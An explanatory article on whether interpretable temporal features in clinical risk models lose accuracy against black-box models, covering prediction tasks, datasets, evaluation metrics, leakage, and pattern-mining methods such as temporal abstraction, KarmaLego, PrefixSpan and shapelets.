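# Do interpretable temporal features lose accuracy against black-box models in clinical risk prediction?

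## What is compared, and how is accuracy measured?

A clinical risk model estimates the chance that a patient will die, develop sepsis, return to hospital or have some other event, based on the patient's record so far. The oldest are scores that staff add up by hand, such as the Apgar score for newborns (1952) and the Simplified Acute Physiology Score for intensive care (1984). *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2019) notes that such scores need few inputs and focus on single abnormal values rather than trends. Electronic records now hold long series of time-stamped measurements, so a model can also use how an illness changes over time.

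One way to predict risk from a patient's record is to compute temporal features, which summarise the record over time, such as a trend, a duration or an ordered pattern of events. A feature set is readable if a clinician can state each feature in clinical language and there are few enough to inspect. The alternative is to give the raw sequence to a black-box model, whose steps from input to prediction a person cannot follow directly. Readable features appeal to doctors because they can check them against what they know of medicine. The question is whether models that use them predict less accurately than black-box models.

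In *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data*, Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) compared an interpretable model with a black-box model on the same 11,035 adults in the intensive care units (ICUs) of one Boston hospital. Both models used the first 24 hours of data to predict death later in the same admission. For a patient who grows less responsive overnight while oxygen saturation drifts below 92%, the interpretable model calculates quantities such as the mean Glasgow Coma Scale (a consciousness score from 3 to 15) over hours 5 to 24, and the time with oxygen saturation below 92.36%. It multiplies each quantity by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk. The coefficient is −5.59 for the mean coma score and 2.04 for the time at low oxygen, so a lower score and a longer time both raise the predicted risk. The black-box model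 is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network. It processes the same 28 vital signs and laboratory values hour by hour, updates 32 internal numbers that have no clinical names, and computes a risk from their final values.

The readable model reached an AUROC of 0.887 and the LSTM 0.900. AUROC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Over five random splits of the patients, the standard errors were 0.006 and 0.022, so the gap of 0.013 is smaller than the LSTM's standard error alone. The readable model that scored 0.887 used 401 derived features, but the list a clinician would read contains only the fifteen or so with the largest coefficients.

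### The prediction task

A prediction task specifies the cohort (which patients count), the observation window (the stretch of record the model may use), the prediction time, the horizon (how far ahead the model looks) and the outcome. In the mortality benchmark of Harutyunyan and colleagues, the cohort is adults with a single ICU stay of at least 48 hours. The window is the first 48 hours, the prediction time is hour 48, and the horizon runs to hospital discharge. The outcome, death before discharge, occurred in 2,797 of 21,139 stays, or 13.23%. Another task in the same benchmark is to predict, every hour from the fourth onwards, whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. Only 2.06% of the 3.4 million hourly prediction times were followed by death within 24 hours.

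Johnson and colleagues included only patients whose stays lasted between 24 and 72 hours. A model used on the ward could not be restricted this way, because nobody at hour 24 knows who will stay longer than 72 hours. The restriction applied to both of their models, so the comparison between them is still valid, but either AUROC may be different in practice.

The choice of time windows matters just as much. Some researchers leave a gap between the end of the observation window and the period in which they count outcomes, while others start counting at once. Pungitore and Subbian, in *Assessment of prediction tasks and time window selection in temporal modeling*, reviewed 92 studies and found that 12 gave no window lengths and only 51 properly reported both the length and the type of the prediction window. In the studies that varied the windows and measured AUROC, it was always higher with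 a longer observation window and lower with a longer gap. An interpretable model with a 48-hour window and a neural network with a 24-hour one therefore perform different tasks, and their scores are not directly comparable.

### What the record contains

A hospital record contains vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, laboratory values such as creatinine, drugs, procedures, and diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). A bedside monitor may record heart rate every few minutes, while a lactate result may appear twice in a stay or not at all.

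The gaps are not random. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, note that the choice of tests depends on the patient's condition and on hospital procedure, and that nurses may record some items less often at weekends. How often staff measure something can therefore predict the outcome by itself. In the readable model above, frequent coma-score checks were associated with higher risk (coefficient 2.23) and frequent haematocrit tests with lower risk (−3.81).

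Most learners need a complete table of numbers, so researchers have to fill in missing values. For their LSTMs, Harutyunyan and colleagues cut each stay into hourly slots and kept the last value in each. They filled empty slots by carrying the previous value forward, or with a preset normal value if staff had never taken the measurement. The LSTMs also received a marker showing which values had been measured rather than filled in. For their logistic regression, they replaced missing summaries with averages from the training patients. Two models that start from the same record may therefore receive different information about what is missing.

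Three public datasets recur in this literature. MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *Time Series Prediction Using Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare*, Morid, Sheng and Dunbar (2021) found it was the most popular source among 77 deep-learning studies. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers 2001 to 2012 and was used in both experiments described so far. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, covers 2008 to 2019 and extends beyond the ICU (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). Including all hospital admissions makes the death rate much lower. In version 2.2, 2.1% of admissions ended in death, compared with 11.6% of ICU stays. The current release, 3.1, has about 94,000 ICU stays, according to the paper *M3*. *LLM4EHR* (2026) reuses the 25 diagnosis labels from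 the MIMIC-III benchmark on MIMIC-IV.

The eICU database covers many hospitals, but in less depth than a single-hospital database. It contains 200,859 unit stays by 139,367 patients at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015 (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database*). EHRSHOT follows fewer people for much longer. It contains the coded histories of 6,739 Stanford patients, with 41.6 million events and 15 prediction tasks (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023, *EHRSHOT*). Some tasks predict outcomes well into the future, such as a first diagnosis of pancreatic cancer within a year of discharge, which has a prevalence of 3.8% (EHRSHOT, *Benchmark Tasks* page).

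### The learners

A learner is the algorithm that turns features or raw data into a risk. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and converts it into a risk, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of the outcome per unit increase in a feature. According to *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression* (2024), logistic regression cannot work directly with a record over time, so the record must first be summarized. Researchers can instead treat every hourly value as a separate input, but the model then doesn't account for hour 6 coming before hour 7.

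A rule list is a series of if-then statements; the first one that fits the patient gives the risk. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to place the patient in a group of similar patients, whose outcome rate becomes the estimate. A person can follow either one if it is small. Gradient-boosted trees, commonly implemented in XGBoost and LightGBM, add together many small trees, often hundreds, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Although each tree is readable, a person can't follow how they all combine to produce the estimate.

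Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry a set of numbers forward from each step to the next. In an LSTM, the memory at step t is cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ, where gₜ is new content computed from the current measurements and the previous state, and fₜ and iₜ are "gates" between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly, with fewer gates and no separate memory. Transformers instead compute, for each event in the record, how much weight to give the others, so a diagnosis from ten years ago can directly affect today's estimate. The transformer that Wornow and colleagues released has 141 million parameters and was trained to predict the next code in the records of 2.57 million patients.

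### Features and learner are separate choices

Researchers often change both the features and the learner, then attribute the result to only one of them. Combining two types of features with two types of learner gives four kinds of model.

| | Simple learner | Opaque learner |
|---|---|---|
| Readable features | Logistic regression on trends and durations | XGBoost on the same trends and durations |
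| Raw record | Logistic regression on every hourly value | LSTM, GRU or transformer on the sequence |

XGBoost is a black-box model even when its input features are readable. A doctor can check that "hours with low oxygen" is a sensible thing to measure, but can't follow how the model combines it with two hundred other features.

Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues tested three of the combinations of input and learner. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.867 on raw hourly values and 0.887 on readable summaries, and an LSTM reached 0.900 on the raw values. They did not train a black-box model on the summaries. If such a model had matched the LSTM, the summaries would have kept everything the LSTM could use, and the 0.013 gap between the LSTM and logistic regression on the summaries, if it is real, would be due to the simpler learner. If the black-box model had scored only 0.887, the gap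 would be due to the summaries.

A fair test of the features therefore compares readable features with raw data in the same kind of opaque model, and a fair test of the learner compares a simple model with an opaque one on the same readable features. A study that only compares a simple model on readable features with an opaque model on raw data can measure the total loss of accuracy, but not how much of it comes from the features and how much from the learner. The benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues makes this kind of comparison, with logistic regression on hand-built summaries against LSTMs on hourly data. They expected better feature engineering to improve the linear models. Their summaries are also hardly readable as a set, because six statistics over seven time periods for each of 17 variables make 714 features, including the skew of a measurement over the last tenth of the window.

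The patients, time windows, variables and tuning effort also have to match. In EHRSHOT, the main baseline is boosted trees trained on the benchmark's own patients, using counts of how often each code occurs, while the transformer had already been trained on millions of other records. Any gap between them therefore combines the effects of the learner, the input and the amount of data. In a cleaner comparison from EHRSHOT, logistic regression and random forests (averages of many trees) performed about as well as the boosted trees when given the same counts.

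### Measures of accuracy

An example with five invented patients can show how the measures work. Two of the patients died and three survived, and two models each predicted every patient's risk of death.

| Patient | Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | died | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | died | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | survived | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| D | survived | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| E | survived | 0.10 | 0.10 |

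AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one patient who died and one who survived, in which the patient who died has the higher predicted risk. A tie counts as half. Here A and B died and C, D and E survived, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. Model 1 ranks A above C, D and E but B above only E, so it gets four of the six pairs right and scores 0.67. Model 2 ranks both A and B above D and E but below C, so it also scores 0.67. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

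Sensitivity and specificity need a threshold, so suppose the ward acts on any risk above 0.45. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Model 1 flags A and C, for a sensitivity of 1/2 and a specificity of 2/3. Model 2 flags A, B and C, for a sensitivity of 1 and the same specificity. Model 2 is therefore better at this threshold, though the AUROCs are equal.

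AUPRC replaces specificity with precision, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and measures the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity (which machine-learning papers call recall). Averaging the precision at the rank of each death gives a simple approximation. Model 1 places the two deaths at ranks 1 and 4, so its average is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Model 2 places them at ranks 2 and 3, so its average is (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58, and Model 1 now looks better.

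McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, explain the difference with a pair of formulas. Let t run over the risks of the patients who had the outcome, let FPR(t) be the share of the other patients who score above t, and let π be the prevalence of the outcome:

AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of [FPR(t) ÷ share of all patients who score above t]

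Because of the extra division, a false alarm near the top of the ranking, where few patients score that high, lowers measured accuracy more than one further down. This lowers Model 2's result because it ranks a survivor first.

Many authors recommend AUPRC for rare outcomes. *Deep Learning for Epidemiologists* (2022), for example, calls it particularly useful under large imbalance. McDermott and colleagues reject this general rule because the choice between AUPRC and AUROC depends on which mistakes matter, and the rarity of the outcome does not determine that. They also show that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups of patients in whom the outcome is more common, though their results were mixed on real data with similar rates across groups. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues also prefer AUROC as the measure of ranking in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical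 decisions* (2024). An uninformative model has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.40 is poor if 40% of patients die but impressive if 2% do, and AUPRCs from cohorts with different outcome rates are not comparable.

Plain accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, is a poor measure for rare outcomes. In the hourly task above, where 2.06% of answers are yes, a program that always answers no is right 97.94% of the time but never warns anyone, so its sensitivity is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5. Van Calster and colleagues call accuracy improper for most clinically relevant thresholds, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can score higher than one with the correct probabilities.

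The ranking measures do not assess calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rate at which the outcome occurs. Among patients given a 10% risk, for example, about 10% should have the outcome. If every risk in the table were divided by 100, both AUROCs would stay at 0.67, but the average predicted risk would drop from 42% to 0.42% in a group where 40% died. The two kinds of model can therefore differ in ways that AUROC does not show. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that their LSTMs were reasonably calibrated on mortality, while their logistic regression consistently overestimated the risk, which a standard correction after training can fix. Statisticians use other measures, such as net benefit, to assess whether acting on the predicted risks would help patients.

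### Leakage

All of these measures assume that the model used only what staff would have known at the prediction time. Leakage occurs when training or testing uses information that would not have been available then, and it can be hard to spot. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of a sepsis model that learns from the antibiotics doctors have already started for sepsis. Time stamps can also mislead, because a blood culture result may be recorded under the time of the blood draw even though it arrived more than a day later.

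Diagnosis codes are the most common source of label leakage, because hospitals finalise them after discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted in-hospital death in MIMIC-IV using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, random forests 0.971 and XGBoost 0.973, with cardiac arrest and brain death among the strongest predictors in the logistic regression. They then reviewed 92 published MIMIC models that predicted outcomes within the same admission and found that 37 (40.2%) used such codes.

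Leakage can distort a comparison between interpretable and black-box models in either direction. If only one model receives the leaky input, it gains an unfair advantage. If both receive it, a real difference can disappear, as the near-tie between those three learners suggests. The effect can be much larger than the differences in dispute. *LeakBench* (2026) reports that AUPRC rose from 0.242 to 0.444 when leaky variables were added to those known at admission. Researchers do catch some cases in their own work. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes an audit of an ICU mortality model whose earlier version used each patient's total length of stay, which is known only at discharge. The new version drops that variable and replaces all the earlier results.

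## How is a patient's record over time turned into readable features?

A simple learner such as logistic regression needs a table with one row per patient and one column per feature. Hospital records don't fit this format because one patient may have seven creatinine results and another thirty, taken at different times. Researchers fill the table in four main ways. They compute summary statistics, find patterns among intervals such as "two days of low blood pressure", find patterns in the order of events, or measure how closely a patient's curve matches a short reference curve.

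In an invented example, staff measured an intensive care patient's mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) and creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail) every 12 hours for three days. The prediction time is hour 72.

| Hour | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure (mmHg) | 74 | 62 | 58 | 61 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
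| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

### Summary statistics

A summary statistic reduces all the readings of one variable in a chosen window to a single number. Over the full 72 hours, the usual ones are:

| Statistic | Mean pressure | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 75 | 2.1 |
| Lowest value | 58 | 0.9 |
| Highest value | 75 | 2.2 |
| Mean | 67.4 | 1.51 |
| Slope per day | +2.5 | +0.5 |
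| Share of time beyond a threshold | 50% below 65 | 50% above 1.3 |
| Number of readings | 7 | 7 |

The slope is the gradient of the straight line that best fits the readings. If tᵢ is the time of a reading in days, yᵢ its value, and t̄ and ȳ the averages, the slope is Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². For creatinine this is 3.5 ÷ 7, or 0.5 mg/dL per day. The share of time is calculated by assuming that each reading holds until the next, so pressure counts as low from hour 12 to hour 48. A clinician could read two of these features as "creatinine rose by 0.5 mg/dL a day and was above 1.3 for half of the three days".

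Changing the time window can change a feature's value considerably. The pressure slope is slightly positive over the full three days, which hides the dip, but it is −16 mmHg per day over the first 24 hours and +5 over the last 24. Thresholds can come from a guideline or from the data. Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues let their training procedure set them, which produced an odd threshold of 92.36% for oxygen saturation. Diagnosis and drug codes have no values to average, so researchers usually count how often each code appears.

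Each of these statistics describes only one variable, so they don't show that this patient's blood pressure fell a day before creatinine rose above normal.

### Temporal abstraction

Temporal abstraction turns time-stamped values into labelled intervals. State abstraction labels each value by its range, such as low, normal or high. Gradient abstraction labels whether the values are rising, falling or stable. Neighbouring readings with the same label then merge into one interval.

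Sheetrit, Brief and Elisha (2023), in *Predicting unplanned readmissions in the intensive care unit*, set out such rules for 17 clinical variables. They treat creatinine as normal between 0.6 and 1.3 mg/dL, and as rising or falling if it changes by more than 0.2. For mean pressure, the normal range is 65 to 80 mmHg and the change must exceed 5. With these ranges, the example patient's fourteen readings become five state intervals:

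| Variable | State | From hour | To hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure | Normal | 0 | 12 |
| Mean pressure | Low | 12 | 48 |
| Mean pressure | Normal | 48 | 72 |
| Creatinine | Normal | 0 | 36 |
| Creatinine | High | 36 | 72 |

Comparing consecutive readings also gives gradient intervals. Creatinine is stable until hour 24, rises until hour 60, and is then stable again. The early step from 0.9 to 1.1 doesn't count as a rise because the change has to be more than 0.2.

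Analysts also have to decide how long a state lasts when there are no readings. The table counts pressure as low until the first normal reading. That is reasonable over a 12-hour gap but not over a week, so *TA4L*, an algorithm for this step, joins intervals only when the gap between them is below a set maximum.

The ranges above come from medical knowledge. The computer scientist Yuval Shahar formalised this approach in 1997 as knowledge-based temporal abstraction, in which the rules can also depend on context. For example, a glucose reading means something different while a dose of insulin is working, and the normal range for weight differs between infants and adults.

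If there are no suitable rules, an algorithm can choose the cut points. Equal-width discretization divides the range of values into equal parts. If creatinine in a dataset runs from 0.4 to 12.4 mg/dL, dividing the range into three puts the cut points at 4.4 and 8.4, and the example patient would be "low" on all three days. Equal-frequency discretization instead puts the same number of readings in each state. Neither method uses the outcome the model is meant to predict.

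Moskovitch and Shahar (2014), in *Classification-driven temporal discretization of multivariate time series*, introduced Temporal Discretization for Classification (TD4C), a method that uses patients' outcomes to choose the cut points that divide readings into states. It starts with about 100 candidate cut points, spaced so that equal numbers of readings lie between them. For each candidate, it calculates how the readings of patients with and without the outcome divide among the resulting states. It keeps the candidate for which the two groups differ most, then repeats the process until it has enough cut points.

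One of the three measures of difference tried for TD4C is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, ½ Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of each group's readings in state i. Suppose 60% of the creatinine readings from patients who died are above 1.3 and 20% are above 2.0, against 15% and 5% of the readings from survivors. The divergence is 0.48 for a cut point at 1.3 and only 0.12 for one at 2.0, so TD4C would choose 1.3. Whichever method sets the cut points, states discard detail (58 mmHg and 40 mmHg are both "low"), which can reduce accuracy.

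### Relations between intervals

In 1983 James Allen defined thirteen ways two time intervals can relate to each other. Six of them are the reverse of another six, as "after" is the reverse of "before". Seven relations are enough if the interval that starts first is always listed first, or the one that ends first when both start together. Moskovitch and Shahar also merged these seven into three broader relations.

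| Relation | Meaning | Merged relation |
|---|---|---|
| A before B | A ends before B starts | Before |
| A meets B | A ends as B starts | Before |
| A overlaps B | A starts first, B starts before A ends, and B ends last | Overlap |
| A contains B | A starts first and ends last | Contain |
| A finished-by B | A starts first and both end together | Contain |
| A starts B | Both start together and A ends first | Contain |
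| A equals B | Both start and end together | Contain |

Clinical times are imprecise, so implementations usually allow a tolerance. If it is one hour, two events 40 minutes apart count as simultaneous.

A time-interval-related pattern (TIRP) is a set of labelled intervals and the temporal relation between every pair. In the example, low pressure runs from hour 12 to 48 and high creatinine from hour 36 to 72, so the patient has the pattern "low pressure overlaps high creatinine". A clinician could read this as "creatinine rose above 1.3 while mean pressure was still below 65, and stayed high after the pressure recovered". Patterns can also combine treatments with measurements. *A pattern mining approach for classifying multivariate temporal data* gives the example of a patient who receives heparin, a drug against blood clots, before their platelet counts start to fall.

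The relation depends on the earlier decision about where a state ends. If low pressure had ended at the last low reading, at hour 36, it would meet high creatinine instead of overlapping it. The merged relation would then be "before", and this patient would no longer have the pattern.

A pattern with k intervals contains k(k − 1)/2 relations, so the number of possible patterns grows very quickly with k. Five variables with three states and three gradients each give 30 labels. With seven possible relations, two intervals can form up to 30 × 30 × 7 = 6,300 patterns, and three intervals up to 30³ × 7³, or about 9.3 million. With the three merged relations, the figures drop to 2,700 and 729,000. Some of these patterns are impossible, since pressure can't be low and high at once, but most are not. Moskovitch and Shahar calculate that five intervals with fixed labels can be arranged in 7¹⁰ = 282,475,249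 ways.

### How KarmaLego finds frequent patterns

Most of these patterns occur in few patients or none, so mining algorithms look only for patterns whose support reaches a chosen minimum. A pattern's support is the share of patients who have it at least once. If 240 of 1,000 patients have low pressure overlapping high creatinine, the support is 24%, which is above a minimum of 20%.

KarmaLego, which Moskovitch and Shahar (2013) introduced in *Fast time intervals mining using the transitivity of temporal relations*, works in two phases. In the Karma phase, it lists the labels and relation of every pair of intervals within each patient's record. The example patient's five state intervals make ten pairs. The algorithm then counts how many patients have each kind of pair and drops the rare kinds.

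In the Lego phase, the algorithm extends each frequent pair with a third interval, each frequent triple with a fourth, and so on. After each extension, it counts how many patients have the new pattern. A longer pattern can't occur in more patients than the shorter pattern inside it, so the algorithm stops extending a pattern once its count falls below the minimum.

Logic also rules out many extensions before any counting. If A is before B and B is before C, then A must be before C. If A overlaps B and B overlaps C, then A can only be before, meet or overlap C. Moskovitch and Shahar give the example of adding a fifth interval to a pattern of four. Once its relation to the fourth is fixed, its relations to the other three could in principle take 7³ = 343 combinations, but only three are consistent with the existing pattern.

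A support threshold can exclude patterns that matter for a rare outcome. Suppose 10% of patients die, and a pattern occurs in 60% of those who die and 5% of survivors. Its overall support is 10.5%, so a 20% threshold would exclude it. For this reason, Moskovitch and Shahar mined each outcome group separately and then pooled the patterns.

The algorithm outputs a tree of patterns, in which each branch adds one interval to the pattern above it. The tree usually contains hundreds to tens of thousands of patterns, according to *Visualization of associative exploration of temporal concepts via frequent patterns* (Malenboim, Grinberg and Moskovitch, 2025). A lower minimum support produces more patterns, and so does a longer maximal gap, which is the longest time the algorithm allows between two intervals in a "before" relation. Researchers either select among the patterns afterward, for instance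 by odds ratio, or restrict the search from the start. Batal, Cooper and colleagues restrict it in *An Efficient Pattern Mining Approach for Event Detection in Multivariate Temporal Data* by building patterns backward in time.

### Sequential patterns

Diagnoses and procedures often appear in the record as dated events without a duration, so there are no intervals to relate. Sequential pattern mining uses only the order of these events. *Targeted Mining of Time-Interval Related Patterns* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cough followed by a fever, which may need a different diagnosis and treatment from a fever followed by a cough.

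*Sequential Pattern Mining to Predict Medical In-Hospital Mortality from Administrative Data* gives the example of a patient with codes for chest pain (R07) and a heart attack (I21) in February, and for angina (I20) in April. The two February codes form an itemset, an unordered group of events. The whole record is the sequence (R07, I21)(I20), which contains the pattern (R07)(I20), or chest pain followed by angina.

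Support means the same as it does for TIRPs. In *Longitudinal Patterns in Clinical and Imaging Measurements Predict Residual Survival in Glioblastoma*, 133 of 304 patients with this brain tumour had a significant drop in their Karnofsky score, which rates how well a person manages daily life. The support of that event was therefore 0.44.

An algorithm can make a sequential pattern longer in two ways. A sequence extension adds a later event, so (R07) becomes (R07)(I20). An itemset extension adds an event at the same time, so (R07) becomes (R07, I21). With 30 kinds of event, there are 900 possible patterns of the form "one event, then another" and 435 possible pairs of different events at the same time.

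The PrefixSpan algorithm finds frequent sequential patterns. For the example patient, we treat the start of each state as an event and leave out the normal states at hour 0. This leaves low pressure (L) at hour 12, high creatinine (H) at hour 36 and a return to normal pressure (N) at hour 48. We also assume that the dataset contains three other patients and that the minimum support is two patients.

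| Patient | Events in order | What follows the first L |
|---|---|---|
| Example patient | L, H, N | H, N |
| Patient 2 | L, N | N |
| Patient 3 | L, H | H |
| Patient 4 | H, L | nothing |

PrefixSpan starts by counting single events. L occurs in four patients, H in three and N in two, so all of them are frequent. It then takes L as a prefix and keeps only the part of each record that follows the first L. H and N each occur in two of these remainders, so "L then H" and "L then N" are also frequent. After "L then H", only the example patient has any events left, so no extension of that pattern can be frequent. Starting from H or N leads to no further frequent patterns. Because the algorithm counts only events that follow a prefix in the records, it doesn't have to generate a long list of candidate patterns and test each one.

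A clinician could read "L then H" as "creatinine went above 1.3 after mean pressure had fallen below 65". Unlike the TIRP, "L then H" doesn't show whether the pressure was still low when creatinine rose.

### Transitive sequential patterns

Estiri, Strasser and colleagues (2020), in *Transitive Sequencing Medical Records for Mining Predictive and Interpretable Temporal Representations*, developed a variant for diagnosis and medication codes. The algorithm keeps only the first record of each code, because hospitals tend to carry old diagnoses forward from one visit to the next, and the later copies are weak evidence of when the patient fell ill. It then creates a feature for every ordered pair of codes. The feature for codes i and j is 1 if the patient has both and i was first recorded no later than j, and 0 otherwise.

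"Transitive" means that a history of A, then B, then C produces the pair A→C as well as A→B and B→C. Estiri and colleagues contrast this with conventional mining, which they say finds only A→B and B→C. That is true of algorithms that accept only neighbouring events, but PrefixSpan allows gaps, so in the example above it counted "L then N" for a patient who had H in between. The clearer differences are that the transitive algorithm ignores repeat records and lists every pair before applying any support threshold.

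Both differences show up in the example patient, who has four distinct events: normal pressure and normal creatinine at hour 0, low pressure at hour 12 and high creatinine at hour 36. Four events at different times would give 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 ordered pairs. This patient has seven, because the two events at hour 0 count in both directions. One of the seven is "low pressure → high creatinine". The method drops the recovery at hour 48 because normal pressure was first recorded at hour 0. Dropping repeats matters less for the chronic diagnoses the method was designed for than for states that come and go.

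An ordered pair of codes can carry more information than either code alone. In the study, 49% of patients with a code for abnormal breathing had heart failure, as did 57% of those with a code for the blood pressure drug captopril and 65% of those with abnormal breathing followed by captopril. Estiri and colleagues suggest that abnormal breathing and a captopril prescription each have many possible causes, but heart failure explains both.

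The drawback is the large number of pairs. The study's patients had 45,767 distinct codes, which formed 137.7 million different ordered pairs. Removing pairs found in fewer than 1% of patients left 1.35 million. Two more filters, which ranked the pairs by how informative they were about the outcome, reduced these to 200.

In *tSPM+; a high-performance algorithm for mining transitive sequential patterns from clinical data*, Hügel, Sax and colleagues (2023) calculate that 5,000 patients with 400 entries each produce 399 million pairs if the algorithm uses every entry. Their faster version also stores the number of days between the two events in each pair, so a model can distinguish a drug started the day after a diagnosis from one started five years later.

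### Shapelets

A shapelet is a short piece of a curve that is typical of patients with a particular outcome. The algorithm compares the numbers directly, so no cut points or labels are necessary. In *Early classification of multivariate temporal observations by extraction of interpretable shapelets*, Ghalwash and Obradovic (2012) define the distance between a shapelet and a patient's curve as the smallest Euclidean distance between the shapelet and any stretch of the curve of the same length. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences.

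Suppose a shapelet consists of the creatinine values 1.0, 1.4 and 1.9, at 12-hour intervals. The example patient has seven readings, so the window has five possible positions:

| Window | Distance |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.9, 1.1, 1.5 | 0.51 |
| 1.1, 1.5, 1.9 | 0.14 |
| 1.5, 1.9, 2.2 | 0.77 |
| 1.9, 2.2, 2.1 | 1.22 |

The distance is 0.14, a close match, which a clinician could read as "at some point creatinine rose from about 1.0 to about 1.9 within a day". The distance depends on level as well as shape, so a patient whose creatinine went from 3.0 to 3.4 to 3.9 is 3.46 away from this shapelet despite having exactly the same rise, unless the researcher first removes differences in level. The readings also have to be equally spaced, so most hospital records would first have to be divided into time slots and have missing values filled in.

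The algorithm takes every piece between a minimum and a maximum length from the training patients' curves as a candidate shapelet. A curve with seven readings has 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 pieces of three to five consecutive readings, so 1,000 patients with seven readings each give 12,000 candidates per variable.

For each candidate shapelet, Ghalwash and Obradovic look for the distance threshold that best separates patients with the outcome from the rest. They choose it by information gain, which is how much uncertainty about the outcome is removed by knowing which patients fall below the threshold. In one of their examples, five curves belong to the target group and four do not. A threshold that captures four of the five target curves and none of the others has an information gain of 0.41. If it also captures one curve from outside the group, the gain falls to 0.16. They then rank the shapelets, favoring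 those that match early in the record.

To cover several variables, the method takes the same stretch of time from each and sets a separate threshold for each one. It was tested on gene expression data from studies of viral infection and drug response. Bedside measurements would be a harder test because they are much less regular.

### How a pattern enters a model

Each pattern an algorithm finds becomes a column in the table, and the researcher chooses what number to put in it. One option is presence, which is 1 if the patient has the pattern and 0 otherwise. Another is the count, called horizontal support in the TIRP literature, which is how many times the pattern occurs in that patient's record. A third is duration, measured from the start of the pattern's first interval to the end of its last and averaged over all occurrences. For shapelets, the number can be the distance or a yes-or-no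 value for whether the distance is below the threshold. Ghalwash and Obradovic use the yes-or-no value and classify a patient by the highest-ranked shapelet that matches.

The example patient has "low pressure overlaps high creatinine" once, from hour 12 to hour 72, so the presence is 1, the count is 1 and the duration is 60 hours. A patient with two such episodes, of 60 and 20 hours, would have a presence of 1, a count of 2 and a duration of 40 hours.

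A logistic regression gives the column a coefficient. If the column records whether the pattern is present and its coefficient is 0.7, having the pattern multiplies the odds of the outcome by e^0.7, or about 2, when all other features stay the same. If the column counts episodes instead, the same coefficient means that each additional episode roughly doubles the odds.

Unlike a feature such as mean creatinine, the mined patterns that serve as columns depend on the data. Researchers often use cross-validation, in which they repeatedly set aside a different part of the data for testing. Moskovitch and Shahar (2014) point out that the patterns must be mined again each time, using only the current training patients. If researchers mine the whole dataset once, the test patients help determine which patterns become features, which is a form of leakage. For a new patient, the software only checks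 for patterns that it found during training.

Another option is to skip the mining and give the labelled intervals directly to a black-box model. *INTERVenE* (Oded and Shahar, 2026) does this with a transformer for patients with diabetes. Each interval becomes two time-stamped inputs, one for its start and one for its end, with names such as "glucose state high, start". The transformer learns internally which combinations of inputs matter, so only the inputs are readable.

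## When does a pattern-based feature count as transparent?

Whether a model with readable inputs, such as INTERVenE, is transparent depends on the definition. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Simulatability means that a person can take a patient's data and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model, for example, provably reaches a unique solution, while deep learning has no such guarantee.

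Suppose a logistic regression has a constant of −2.5 and uses four patterns, one of which is "low pressure overlaps high creatinine", with a coefficient of 0.7. A patient with none of the patterns has a risk of 1/(1 + e^2.5), or 8%. A patient with only this one has a risk of 1/(1 + e^1.8), or 14%. The model is simulatable, because a clinician can check this with a calculator, and decomposable, because the clinician can explain the coefficient as a doubling of the odds. The 401-feature regression of Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues is still decomposable, but it isn't simulatable, because 401 products are too many to add up at the bedside. For this reason Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature, and a large one can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

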